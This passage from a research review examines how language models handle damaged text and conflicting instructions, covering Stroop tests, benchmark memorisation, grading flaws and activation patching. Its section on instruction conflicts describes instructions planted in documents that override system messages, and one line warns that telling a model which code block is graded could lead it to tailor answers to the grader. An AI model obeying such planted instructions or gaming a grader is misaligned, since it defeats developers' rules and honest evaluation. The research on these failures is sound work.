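| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.3 | 33.9 | 90.5 | 47.7 | 99.6 | 41.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 | 84.9 | 2.3 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 | 89.1 | 0.0 | 100 | 6.2 |
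| Mistral-Large | 83.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 100 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 | 74.9 | 53.7 | 100 | 99.5 |

Splitting the instructions between messages usually did little harm, although Claude 3 Sonnet lost 12.5 points on format. Conflicts between instructions did far more harm. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B both scored 100% on classification without a conflict, but with one, Llama-3.1-70B scored 6.2% and Qwen2-72B scored 99.5%, so skill at a task doesn't predict which instruction a model will follow. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead to OpenAI's training on ranked instructions.

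A low score means only that the model broke the ranking the researchers chose. Many developers reveal little about how they train models to handle system messages, so a model may have had no reason to learn this ranking. All the models in this table and the previous one date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The latest message matters a great deal in longer conversations. When the system message set format rules and nothing conflicted with them, the six models in the table averaged 79.6% on the second turn. Conflicts in the previous turn lowered the average to 68.9% or 59.5%, depending on how much of that turn conflicted. When the user's latest message conflicted as well, the average fell to 17.7%. When the current turn set the rules instead and an earlier turn contradicted them, the models scored 84.2%, nearly as high as with no earlier turn. The models seem to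 have learned that a new request replaces an old one. Users usually want this, but it is wrong when a developer's rule is supposed to last.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how strictly the instructions were worded, which should make no difference under the ranking. A strict instruction told the model, for example, to output nothing except the Spanish translation. On tasks that required writing a text, the average score was 28.3% when both instructions were mild. It rose to 50.6% when only the system message was strict and fell to 10.4% when only the conflicting instruction was.

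They then stated the full ranking at the start of the system message, but this brought no clear improvement. Llama-3.1-70B's average over all nine tasks rose from 14.0% to 17.1%, while GPT-4o's score on the verb, writing and classification tasks fell from 71.7% to 65.7%. Geng and colleagues had found a much larger improvement from labelling the constraints, perhaps because a model given only a general ranking must still work out which sentences are instructions and what rank each has.

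### An instruction against a habit

An instruction can also compete with a habit. In the Stroop test, which psychologists have used since the 1930s, people see colour words printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. If "BLUE" is in red ink, the answer is "red". People are slower when the word and the ink differ because reading is automatic, but they remain accurate even on long lists.

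Patel, Wang and Fan gave this test to language models in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), which was published in peer-reviewed form in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, they gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of 1 to 40 words and asked the models either to read the words or to name their colours. The words and colours matched, differed or were mixed. Two further conditions used coloured office words and coloured rows of the letter X.

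When the words and colours differed, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly on lists of 5 words, 57% on lists of 10 and 15% on lists of 40, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. In mixed lists, accuracy on the words that didn't match their colours fell to almost zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. (Dolan gives lower figures for 40 words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude, which may come from the mixed lists.)

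According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy stayed excellent on long lists when words and colours matched. This is weak evidence that the models could still name colours, because reading the words would give the same answers. The rows of X are a better control. The models named the colours of the rows of X almost perfectly, so they could identify the colours and report them in order when there was no word to read.

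The length effect may come partly from the way models write lists. Each answer becomes part of the context for the next, so a model that mistakenly gives a word instead of its colour may keep doing so. This would also explain why mixed lists were harder, since the correct answer for a word that matches its colour is the same as if the model had read the word. Asking for the colour of just one word in a long list would test this.

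Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers are fundamentally limited in resolving such conflicts over long contexts. But Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, and that models which wrote code tended to solve the task perfectly. He regards code and written reasoning as ways of avoiding the test, because they let the model answer without suppressing the habit. They still solve the problem for someone who only needs the model to follow the instruction.

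*CogBattery* (2026) also found a large Stroop effect, using tests presented as text. When word and colour differed, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, and people's from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models gave the word instead of the colour 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. The models' accuracy fell by about 32 points more than people's overall, but by only 9 points more among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. These nine models had no general inability to withhold a response. On a go/no-go test, which requires responding to some signals but not others, they made no false alarms, while people made them 21.4% of the time.

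A prompt can also conflict with the usual meaning of a word. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) measured how strongly the usual meaning interferes when a prompt gives the word a new meaning. The models tested included several with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Interference appeared in 70% of cases where the new meaning was the opposite of the old one, and in 92% where it was arbitrary. Interference was stronger when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule in a game than as part of a technical document.

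### Noticing, rejecting and confusing the source

If a model summarizes the document in English, it may not have registered "Reply in French" as an instruction, or may have recognised the instruction and rejected it. If it replies in French, it may have mistaken the sentence for the user's request, or may have identified the document as the source and followed the sentence anyway.

Models sometimes mention a conflict in their replies, but this does not ensure that they resolve it correctly. When only the system and user roles indicated priority, Geng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B mentioned the conflict in 20.3% of its replies, GPT-4o in 12.0% and Qwen in 0.1%. In the replies that mentioned it, Llama followed the system message 30.7% of the time, the user 37.7% of the time and neither 31.6% of the time. GPT-4o followed the user in only 0.7% of such replies, but it followed neither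 in 51.4%.

If a reply doesn't mention the conflict, a reader can't tell from it whether the model rejected the lower-ranked instruction or never noticed it. Wallace and colleagues describe training that rewards a model for answering as if that instruction were absent, so a model that has learned to reject it should give the same reply as one that missed it.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in the tasks where the system message asked for verbs, a written text or a classification, 61% of the errors followed only the user's instruction. The model did both tasks in another 9% and blended them in 10%. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, returned the verbs in Spanish, so it had evidently processed both instructions but treated them as compatible.

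In a further 18% of the errors, the conflicting instruction distracted the model, but the model did not carry it out. For example, a model asked to list the verbs in the user's message might list those in the passage but omit "translate", which was also in the message. The model seems to have recognised that sentence as an instruction and did not follow it, but failed to treat it as text to analyse.

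A model can also recognise a task and still make mistakes on it. In a conversation described in PNAS Nexus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten mismatched colour words with no instructions. It identified the Stroop test and began matching words to colours, but got only seven of the ten right.

Models can often keep track of who said what in a text. In *CogBattery*, they were more accurate than people at remembering the source of a statement in all three conditions tested, which included direct and indirect speech. Confusion over instructions may therefore have less to do with identifying the source than with deciding how much authority it has. If a document contained "Reply in French" and the model summarized it in French, an experimenter could test this by asking the model who wrote the instruction. If the model named the document, it could identify the source, though it might not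 have used that information when it wrote the summary.

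## What can reading behaviour show about the mechanism behind it?

When a model answers correctly from badly damaged text, the answer is evidence that it reconstructed the text or understood the context, but only if a model that did neither would have been less likely to get it right.

### When does a result favour one explanation?

Suppose a model solves a scrambled problem from GSM8K. It may have recovered the words and worked out the answer (hypothesis $R$). Or it may have made out just enough to recognise the problem from its training, and then recalled the answer (hypothesis $M$). Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result $D$ on the odds between the two:

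$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(M \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid M)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each hypothesis. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.9 under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing a thousand more problems of the same kind doesn't change them either, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1.

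Changing a number before scrambling the words works much better. Suppose that in the original problem a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, so the answer is 3. Changing the 2 to a 6 makes the answer 9. A model that reads the problem ($R$) should then usually answer 9, while one that recalls the published answer ($M$) should usually answer 3. If the probability of answering 9 is 0.85 under $R$ and 0.05 under $M$, an answer of 9 has a likelihood ratio of 17 in favour of $R$. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then give $R$ a probability of 17/18, or about 94%. The 0.85 and 0.05 are invented, but any plausible values would favour $R$.

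The claim that a model uses the rest of a sentence to choose between "form" and "from" can be tested, because it predicts that the choice will change when the sentence changes and the scrambled letters stay the same. The claim that the model "understands the context" is harder to test, because it predicts nothing definite until someone says what a model without understanding would do differently.

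### Recognising a known problem

The web text that models train on can include test problems and their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for signs of this by giving models only the beginning of a problem. When Qwen2.5-7B received "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and gave the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

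The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the text. The 30 AIME 2025 problems are newer than the models.

| Model | MATH-500, 40% | 60% | 80% | AIME 2025, 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 21.2 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

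With 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, raised its MATH-500 score. The training might have drawn out memorised answers, or Qwen might have been so good at mathematics that it could improve even with uninformative rewards. Wu and colleagues then tested these explanations on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that Qwen had never seen. If ability were the reason, random rewards should have helped on these too, but only correct rewards gave steady gains.

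Wu and colleagues conclude that ability cannot be the explanation. But long calculations with decimal answers are not only newer than the competition problems but also a different kind of problem, so a model might be good at competition problems without being good at these calculations. New competition problems would be a closer control.

Completing a problem doesn't prove that a model memorised it either, since all three models completed some AIME problems from 80% of the text. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often such false alarms occur, using seven models and problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The models exactly completed 8.6% of these problems when given 80% of the text, and none when given 40% or 60%. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess from what comes before.

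A looser criterion, which counts completions that largely overlap with the original, gives more false alarms. By this criterion, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems that had at most 8 words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. To separate memory from guesswork, Anand checked whether models from other families completed the same problem. Excluding problems that those models came close to completing reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate from 22.6% to 11.4%, and the rates of the five models outside its family to below 2%. However, this correction would also remove genuine memories if every family had memorised the same well-known problem.

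The completion test can miss exposure as well. DeepSeek made two of the models, including the 7B model in the table, by further training versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Neither showed much recall in Anand's test. The further training may have removed the exact wording but left the advantage in place, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Models may also have scored higher on Zhuo and colleagues' scrambled GSM8K problems because they recognised them. Accuracy fell as the scrambling increased, but this does not rule out recognition, because a model must make out some of the words to recognise a problem. Changing the quantities or using new problems would be a much better test.

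### Words the model did not need

A model may also get a question right because the undamaged text is enough to answer it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) removed the question and gave twelve models only the answer options. All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of the school science questions in ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

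How to interpret a score on damaged questions depends on the baseline. Suppose a model scores 95% on clean questions, 80% on damaged ones and 56% with no question. It kept 55 of its 70 points (79%) above the 25% expected from guessing, but only 24 of its 39 points (62%) above its score without the question.

Experimenters need to measure this baseline for each model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports how models scored on 400 legal questions that had passed a filter when they were shown only the answer options. GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% and Claude Sonnet 34.3%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 23.1%, which is no better than guessing.

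Some of these successes come from superficial clues. In one ARC question, the task was to choose the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

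But models also tried to work out the missing question. When they did this on ARC and chose the right option, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw. Working out the question from the answer options does use context in a meaningful sense, but it isn't evidence that the model can read damaged words. An experimenter who damaged the question could easily mistake this inference for reading.

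A similar control for other kinds of text replaces the damaged words with blanks. If accuracy falls, the remains of those words gave the model useful information, and if it stays the same, the model did not need them.

### Answers in the wrong form

Damage can change how a model writes its answer without changing which answer it reaches. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that scoring methods can turn such differences into apparent failures. They worded the prompts for each benchmark in twelve ways and tested seven models. When a program scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range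 of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It may be a slip for 1.7.)

Human annotators largely agreed with the judge. Careful scoring rules can also work. On mathematics problems, for example, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's.

Prompt format can also distort comparisons of a model before and after training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues put the questions in the standard chat format, which it had not learned to use. Much of its apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the score it already had without that format.

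### Why typos seemed to improve Claude Haiku

The clearest example of a scoring error in this literature comes from a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Adding typos made Haiku's accuracy go up*. The experimenters added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and tested several Claude models with extended reasoning switched off. At the highest typo rate, 16%, a sentence might begin "Thhe qucuk brown fox jjmuups over the azy dog". As the rate rose to 16%, Claude Opus's accuracy dropped by 9%, but the smaller Claude Haiku's rose by 22%.

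The experimenters first suspected that Haiku tried harder when text was harder to read, much as students in some studies remembered material better when it was in a difficult font. More effort should have made Haiku's answers longer, but both models' answers became shorter as the typo rate rose.

They then looked for the effect elsewhere. Typos improved the performance of both Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 on BigCodeBench, but not that of small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Typos lowered Haiku's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond, although a general increase in effort should have raised it there too.

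Haiku's measured accuracy rose with the typo rate because of a flaw in the grading program. Haiku and Opus often wrote several blocks of code for a single task, and the program scored only the last one. With more typos, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program missed fewer correct solutions. When the experimenters scored every block, Haiku's accuracy no longer rose with the typo rate.

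This also explains why answer length was a poor measure of effort. A reply with one code block is usually shorter than one with several, however hard the task was for the model. The rescoring is far stronger evidence, because the gain should survive it under the effort hypothesis but disappear under the grading hypothesis.

A reader of the post suggested another explanation, that typos split words into more tokens and so give the model more computation before it answers. This does not explain why the gain disappeared after rescoring, or why typos did not help on the other benchmarks, either. The post does not explain why typos made Haiku write fewer blocks.

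In these experiments, the choice of grader affected scores more than most of the damage did. BigCodeBench's official program takes the longest valid block of Python, while another widely available version takes the first block. The experimenters raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53% by adjusting only their own grader. Telling the model which block counts would be a simple control, although the experimenters warn that it could encourage a model to tailor its answer to the grader.

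### Averages that stay the same

Even with good scoring, a model can have a steady average and still treat the clean and altered text differently. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve wordings. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, but it answered 14% of the questions correctly under some wordings and wrongly under others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%. The researchers present these results as evidence that wording has little effect, which seems too strong a conclusion for GPQA.

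Comparing the answers question by question reveals these flips, and repeating the clean test shows how many occur by chance, as Zhang and colleagues did when they measured the effects of nonsense. The pattern of flips can also help identify their cause. Zhu and colleagues found that swaps in numerals changed far more answers than swaps elsewhere, which is evidence about the source of the errors that an average could not provide.

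### Competence and performance

These confounds can also make a model look worse than it is. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Performance can be a poor guide to competence, as when a student passes a test by cheating or fails it because of nerves. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without referring to human knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

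A model's score can overstate its ability if it recognises a benchmark problem. Llama-3.1-70B's score seems instead to have understated its ability. The model failed most problems containing invisible characters until it saw a worked example of the clean-up, so its low score was not simply due to an inability to read.

The way an experimenter asks for an answer can add a separate difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment on grammar by Hu and Frank. Asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better tests both its grammar and its ability to judge sentences on request. Comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences tests its grammar more directly, and often produced better results.

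*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, competence lies in the probabilities a model assigns to text and performance in its answers to prompts. Typos themselves lower the probability of a sentence, so for damaged text it would be better to compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" after "The capital of Frnace is" than to measure the probability of the whole sentence.

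Limits on computation can hide competence too. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

One could blame any failure on some outside factor, so such an explanation should make a testable prediction. If the format or a limit on computation caused the failure, removing that cause should restore performance, and the worked example did partly restore Llama's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has an ability.

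Comparing language models with people requires similar conditions for both. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. A typo also changes the input differently for each, because a person sees letters and a model receives tokens.

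It would be unfair to deny a model competence just because its method differs from people's. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general way to add. Only the general method counts as competence, whether or not people add that way. For scrambled text, this suggests testing rare words and words from new contexts, where a memorised list of common misspellings would be little help.

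### Reading over time and all at once

People read a few words at a time, slow down when a word is difficult, and go back if a sentence stops making sense. A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, layer by layer. A longer prompt takes more computation, but it does not give the model more steps that each build on the last, because the number of layers is usually fixed. The model can take further steps only while it writes its output.

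The students in the experiment by Rayner and colleagues slowed down over transposed letters but still answered questions accurately. A model that answers at once can't spend longer on a difficult word, so its difficulty has to appear as errors or lower probabilities. If people slow down and a model makes mistakes, they may still have had trouble with the same words.

Writing a chain of thought is closer to rereading, since the model can return to the damaged text at each step. But the length of what it writes can't be treated as a reading time, because it also depends on how much the model explains and, as with Haiku, on how many versions of the answer it offers.

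### Predicting how long people take to read

Researchers can still compare a model's probabilities with human reading times. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, the same quantity that NLL averages over tokens. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. Beyond a certain point, however, better language models predict reading times less accurately.

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times depend largely on very simple statistics. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words. An n-gram model uses counts from a large collection of text to predict each word from the *n* − 1 words before it. A unigram model uses only the word's own frequency, and a bigram model uses one previous word.

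One study used eye-tracking data from 470 people reading 55 short passages, and calculated n-gram surprisal from six collections of text. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated best with reading time. The correlation weakened as the sequences grew longer, even though longer sequences contain more context.

Michaelov and Levy then compared the same reading times with predictions by the Pythia models at different stages of training. The models fitted reading times best early in training, at about the stage when their predictions were most like those of n-grams. Both the fit and the similarity to n-grams declined as training continued. Michaelov and Levy found the same general pattern when they repeated the test with two more families of models and with data from 14 people reading a novel.

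For the Pythia models on the short passages, resemblance to bigrams and fit to the time people spent on a word before first leaving it rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.993. This means that the models most like bigrams also fitted reading times best, not that they predicted reading times almost perfectly. Any two quantities that peak at the same stage of training will correlate strongly, so something else that changes at that stage could be the cause. However, earlier studies found that limiting a model's context also improved its fit, which makes it more plausible that the resemblance to bigrams explains the result.

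The timing of eye movements gives another reason to expect simple statistics to matter. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and preparing the next eye movement takes 110 to 150 milliseconds. Readers may therefore decide to move on before they have fully combined the word with the rest of the sentence.

Michaelov and Levy point out that more distant context also affects reading, and that more powerful models better predict other signs of language processing. They do not claim that people read by using n-grams alone. Reading time is only one measure of what a reader does, and much of comprehension may barely affect it.

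A good fit to reading times is weak evidence that a model reads as people do. A table of word pairs fits reading times fairly well but could not answer a question about the passage. A larger model's worse fit does not mean that it understands less, since larger models are better at predicting text.

Letter swaps at the beginning, inside and at the end of words might rank in the same order for a model's errors as for the reading delays that Rayner and colleagues measured. This would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because three conditions can come in only six orders, so a match would occur one time in six by chance. A more convincing test would be to predict the size of the effect for many individual words, including words for which two proposed mechanisms would produce different effects.

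### What behavioural tests can rule out

Behavioural tests are often better at refuting a mechanism than at establishing one. Several mechanisms can produce the same correct answer, but if a proposed mechanism implies an answer the model doesn't give, that is evidence against it. For example, the Qwen3 models' uneven scores on scrambled text ruled out rotary encoding as the whole explanation, without anyone looking inside the models.

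A test can also show that a task does not require a certain mechanism, if a system without that mechanism succeeds. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) argues that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for a visual task that earlier work had linked to them. In language, results from the RoBERTa version without position encoding showed that most of QQP does not require word order, though the normal model may still use it there.

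Like any other result, these refutations depend on the controls. A prediction may fail because the proposed mechanism is wrong, or because an assumption about the questions, the prompt or the scoring is wrong. For example, with the original grading program, the Haiku data seemed to refute the idea that typos make programming tasks harder.

Behaviour also matters for its own sake. Someone who mistypes a request needs to know whether the answer will be right, and a test at a realistic typo rate measures how often it is, even if nobody can explain the result. The experimenters in the Haiku case put the human typo rate at about 3% and found the models mostly robust up to that level. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on behaviour to study commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku, because the developers do not publish the weights. With open models, they can also check whether the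 hidden states change as expected under a proposed mechanism.

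## What do measurements inside the model add?

When a model's weights are public, researchers can record its hidden states as it processes damaged text, turn the states from layers before the last into predictions, and replace some states with those from a run on clean text. The results help show where in the model the damage matters, but much less about how the model reads a damaged word correctly.

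### Comparing hidden states

To see how much damage changes a model's internal state, an experimenter runs the model on the clean and the damaged text and compares the two runs layer by layer. Because the runs often have different numbers of tokens, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, first averaged the hidden states of all the tokens at each layer. They then calculated the cosine divergence between the averages:

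$$\text{divergence}(L) = 1 - \cos\left(\bar{h}_{\text{clean}}^{(L)},\ \bar{h}_{\text{damaged}}^{(L)}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}^{(L)}$ is the average hidden state at layer $L$. If the averages were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the divergence 0.04. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Averaging removes the need to match tokens, but it loses detail. One misread quantity in a long arithmetic problem may hardly change the average yet still make the answer wrong. A small shift shared by every token can also raise the divergence even if the model reads every word correctly.

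Chan and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which keeps the tokens separate. For each run, it puts a layer's hidden states in a table with one row per token, then compares how the rows relate to one another in the two tables. A score of 1 means the relations are the same. Both tables must have the same number of rows.

### Reading out a prediction at each layer

A model normally turns only its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

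$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, h^{(l)}\right)$$

The matrix $W_U$ gives every vocabulary entry a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, after "The capital of Frnace is", "Paris" might rank tenth at layer 15 and first at layer 20. An experimenter can compare the readouts for clean and damaged text to find the first layer at which the most probable token differs.

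The logit lens converts hidden states into next-token predictions with a step that training fits to the last layer, so it may miss information in earlier layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared the logit lens with swaps of hidden states between two contexts of the same ambiguous word. In Llama, the logit lens showed extreme differences between the contexts in the late layers, but swaps already had a large effect in the middle layers. After a swap in the middle layers, 66% to 78% of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the other context, compared with 23% to 34% after an early swap and about 95% after a late one.

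### Activation patching

Swapping hidden states is a form of activation patching. An experimenter first runs the model on clean text and stores its internal values, then runs it on damaged text and records the output. The experimenter then runs the damaged text again, but replaces one internal value, such as the output of an attention head, with the stored clean value, and the later layers compute their values from the altered state.

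Chan and colleagues express the effect as the share of the damage that the patch undoes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{damaged}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{damaged}}} \times 100$$

$O$ can be any measure of the output, such as mean NLL. GPT-2's mean NLL was 3.92 on clean text and 8.57 when random tokens replaced 30% of the tokens. Suppose patching one head lowers the NLL on the corrupted text to 7.64. The recovery is then (7.64 − 8.57) / (3.92 − 8.57) = −0.93 / −4.65, or 20%. If the patch raised the NLL to 9.50 instead, the recovery would be −20%.

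Other studies use "recovery" to mean the share of wrong answers that a patch corrects. That percentage is not comparable to the share of the rise in NLL that a patch undoes, because a patch could undo 20% of the rise without correcting any answers.

### When the tokens no longer line up

Patching requires each position in the damaged text to correspond to a position in the clean text, and typos often break this correspondence. In "The doctor moved", the third token is "moved". With GPT-4o's tokenizer, "The doctro moved" has "ro" in third place and "moved" in fourth. Copying the third hidden state from the clean run would put the state for "moved" at the position of "ro", and every later position would be misaligned too.

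Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by patching only texts with randomly replaced or shuffled tokens, which have the same number of tokens as the originals, so their patching results don't cover typos. For CKA, they cut both texts to 128 tokens, which makes the tables the same size but can pair unrelated words. Similarity was lowest for character damage and typos and fairly high for shuffling, but they caution that misaligned tokens may explain part of this difference.

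### Rankings that depend on the measure

Chan and colleagues compared six kinds of damage on 300 Wikipedia passages. They measured NLL and output divergence, which is the number of edits needed to turn the model's continuation of the damaged text into its continuation of the clean text, divided by the length of the longer continuation. A divergence of zero means the continuations are identical. The table gives their results for GPT-2.

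| Damage | Output divergence, 5% rate | NLL, 5% | Output divergence, 30% rate | NLL, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 6.10 | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.514 | 5.91 | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 4.81 | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.205 | 4.67 | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 4.21 | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 4.37 | 0.387 | 6.02 |

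At a 30% corruption rate, random characters changed the generated text much more than random tokens did, but random tokens produced a higher negative log-likelihood (NLL). Chan and colleagues conclude that how much the generated text changes does not always match how much the model's confidence changes.

The reversal appears only at higher rates. At 5%, random characters did more harm by both measures. The reversal probably occurs partly because corrupting a given share of characters damages far more words than corrupting the same share of tokens, so random tokens leave the model more of the original text to continue from. But a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary is extremely improbable, and it will raise the NLL sharply if the score includes it. At a 50% rate, the NLL for random tokens reached 10.24, close to the 10.82 that a model would score if it gave all 50,257 entries in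 GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability.

Chan and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison between random tokens and tokens chosen to raise the NLL as much as possible. They used the same positions for both, so any difference must come from the choice of replacement. At a 30% rate, the chosen tokens raised GPT-2's NLL to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for the random ones, and changed its hidden states more. The chosen tokens also produced higher NLL and output divergence in all six models tested, four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

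### Copying heads

Chan and colleagues also looked for the attention heads whose clean outputs best restored GPT-2's predictions. They gave each of the model's 144 heads a copying score by passing 5,000 token embeddings through the head's matrices and counting how often the original token ranked among the top five tokens in the output.

Heads with higher copying scores tended to produce more recovery. The rank correlation between copying score and NLL recovery was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones, while the correlations for three other types of head ranged from −0.15 to 0.25. The copying correlations were still 0.73 and 0.51 after the researchers averaged the repeated measurements of each head and accounted for its layer and the size of its weights. This suggests that copying heads don't produce more recovery merely because they sit in influential layers or have large outputs.

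This doesn't prove that copying causes the recovery. Heads that copy may also influence the output in other ways, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The patch could also produce the correlation. If a random token has replaced "Paris", the clean output of a copying head may contain "Paris", so patching that head gives the model a word it could not have got from the damaged text. The result shows that the head's clean output is useful, but not that GPT-2 relies on the head to cope with damage. A closer test would remove only the copying part of the head's output and measure how much recovery remains.

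### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Labiosa and colleagues asked whether the layers where damaged text changes the hidden states most are also the layers where putting back the clean hidden states restores the answer. They added typos or scanning errors to GSM8K problems at a rate of 5% per character, changed spacing or case or added speech-like errors at a rate of 10%, and replaced 20% of words with homophones.

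In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large in the early layers and shrank by 21% to 60% by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew towards the output. Wei and colleagues, however, had found that a scrambled word's hidden state became more like the original word's as it passed through Llama models. The two results are compatible because Wei and colleagues followed a single word, whereas the divergence is averaged over the whole problem.

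More divergence did not mean more wrong answers. With three other kinds of character error, Llama-3-8B's divergence at the last layer was four to five times that of Phi-3.5, but Llama still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved on clean text, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi.

For the patching test, the researchers took problems that a model had solved on clean text but failed on damaged text. They replaced the hidden state at one layer at a time and counted how many answers became correct. As a control, they patched every layer at once, which should restore nearly all the answers, so a low result means the procedure is unreliable for that model. As a second control, they patched with random noise to measure how often an arbitrary disturbance corrects an answer.

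Only Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3-8B (90%) reached the required 80% on the first control. Gemma reached 60%, Qwen2.5-7B 67% and Mistral at most 65%. Misaligned tokens could be one cause of the low scores, since the method description doesn't explain how typos that change the number of tokens are handled.

Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers that change most are not the ones where patching, or restoring the clean state, helps most. Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi and at layer 1 in Llama. Across layers, the correlation between divergence and patching recovery was −0.88 for Phi and −0.72 for Llama.

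The Llama result supports this, but we may learn little from it about how the model handles typos. If the patch covers the whole problem, an early patch gives clean states to all the layers above it. A late patch leaves damaged states in the layers below, and the model attends to them again whenever it writes another answer token. So early patches should work better on long answers in almost any model. In Llama, divergence also grows with depth, and these two trends alone would produce a negative correlation.

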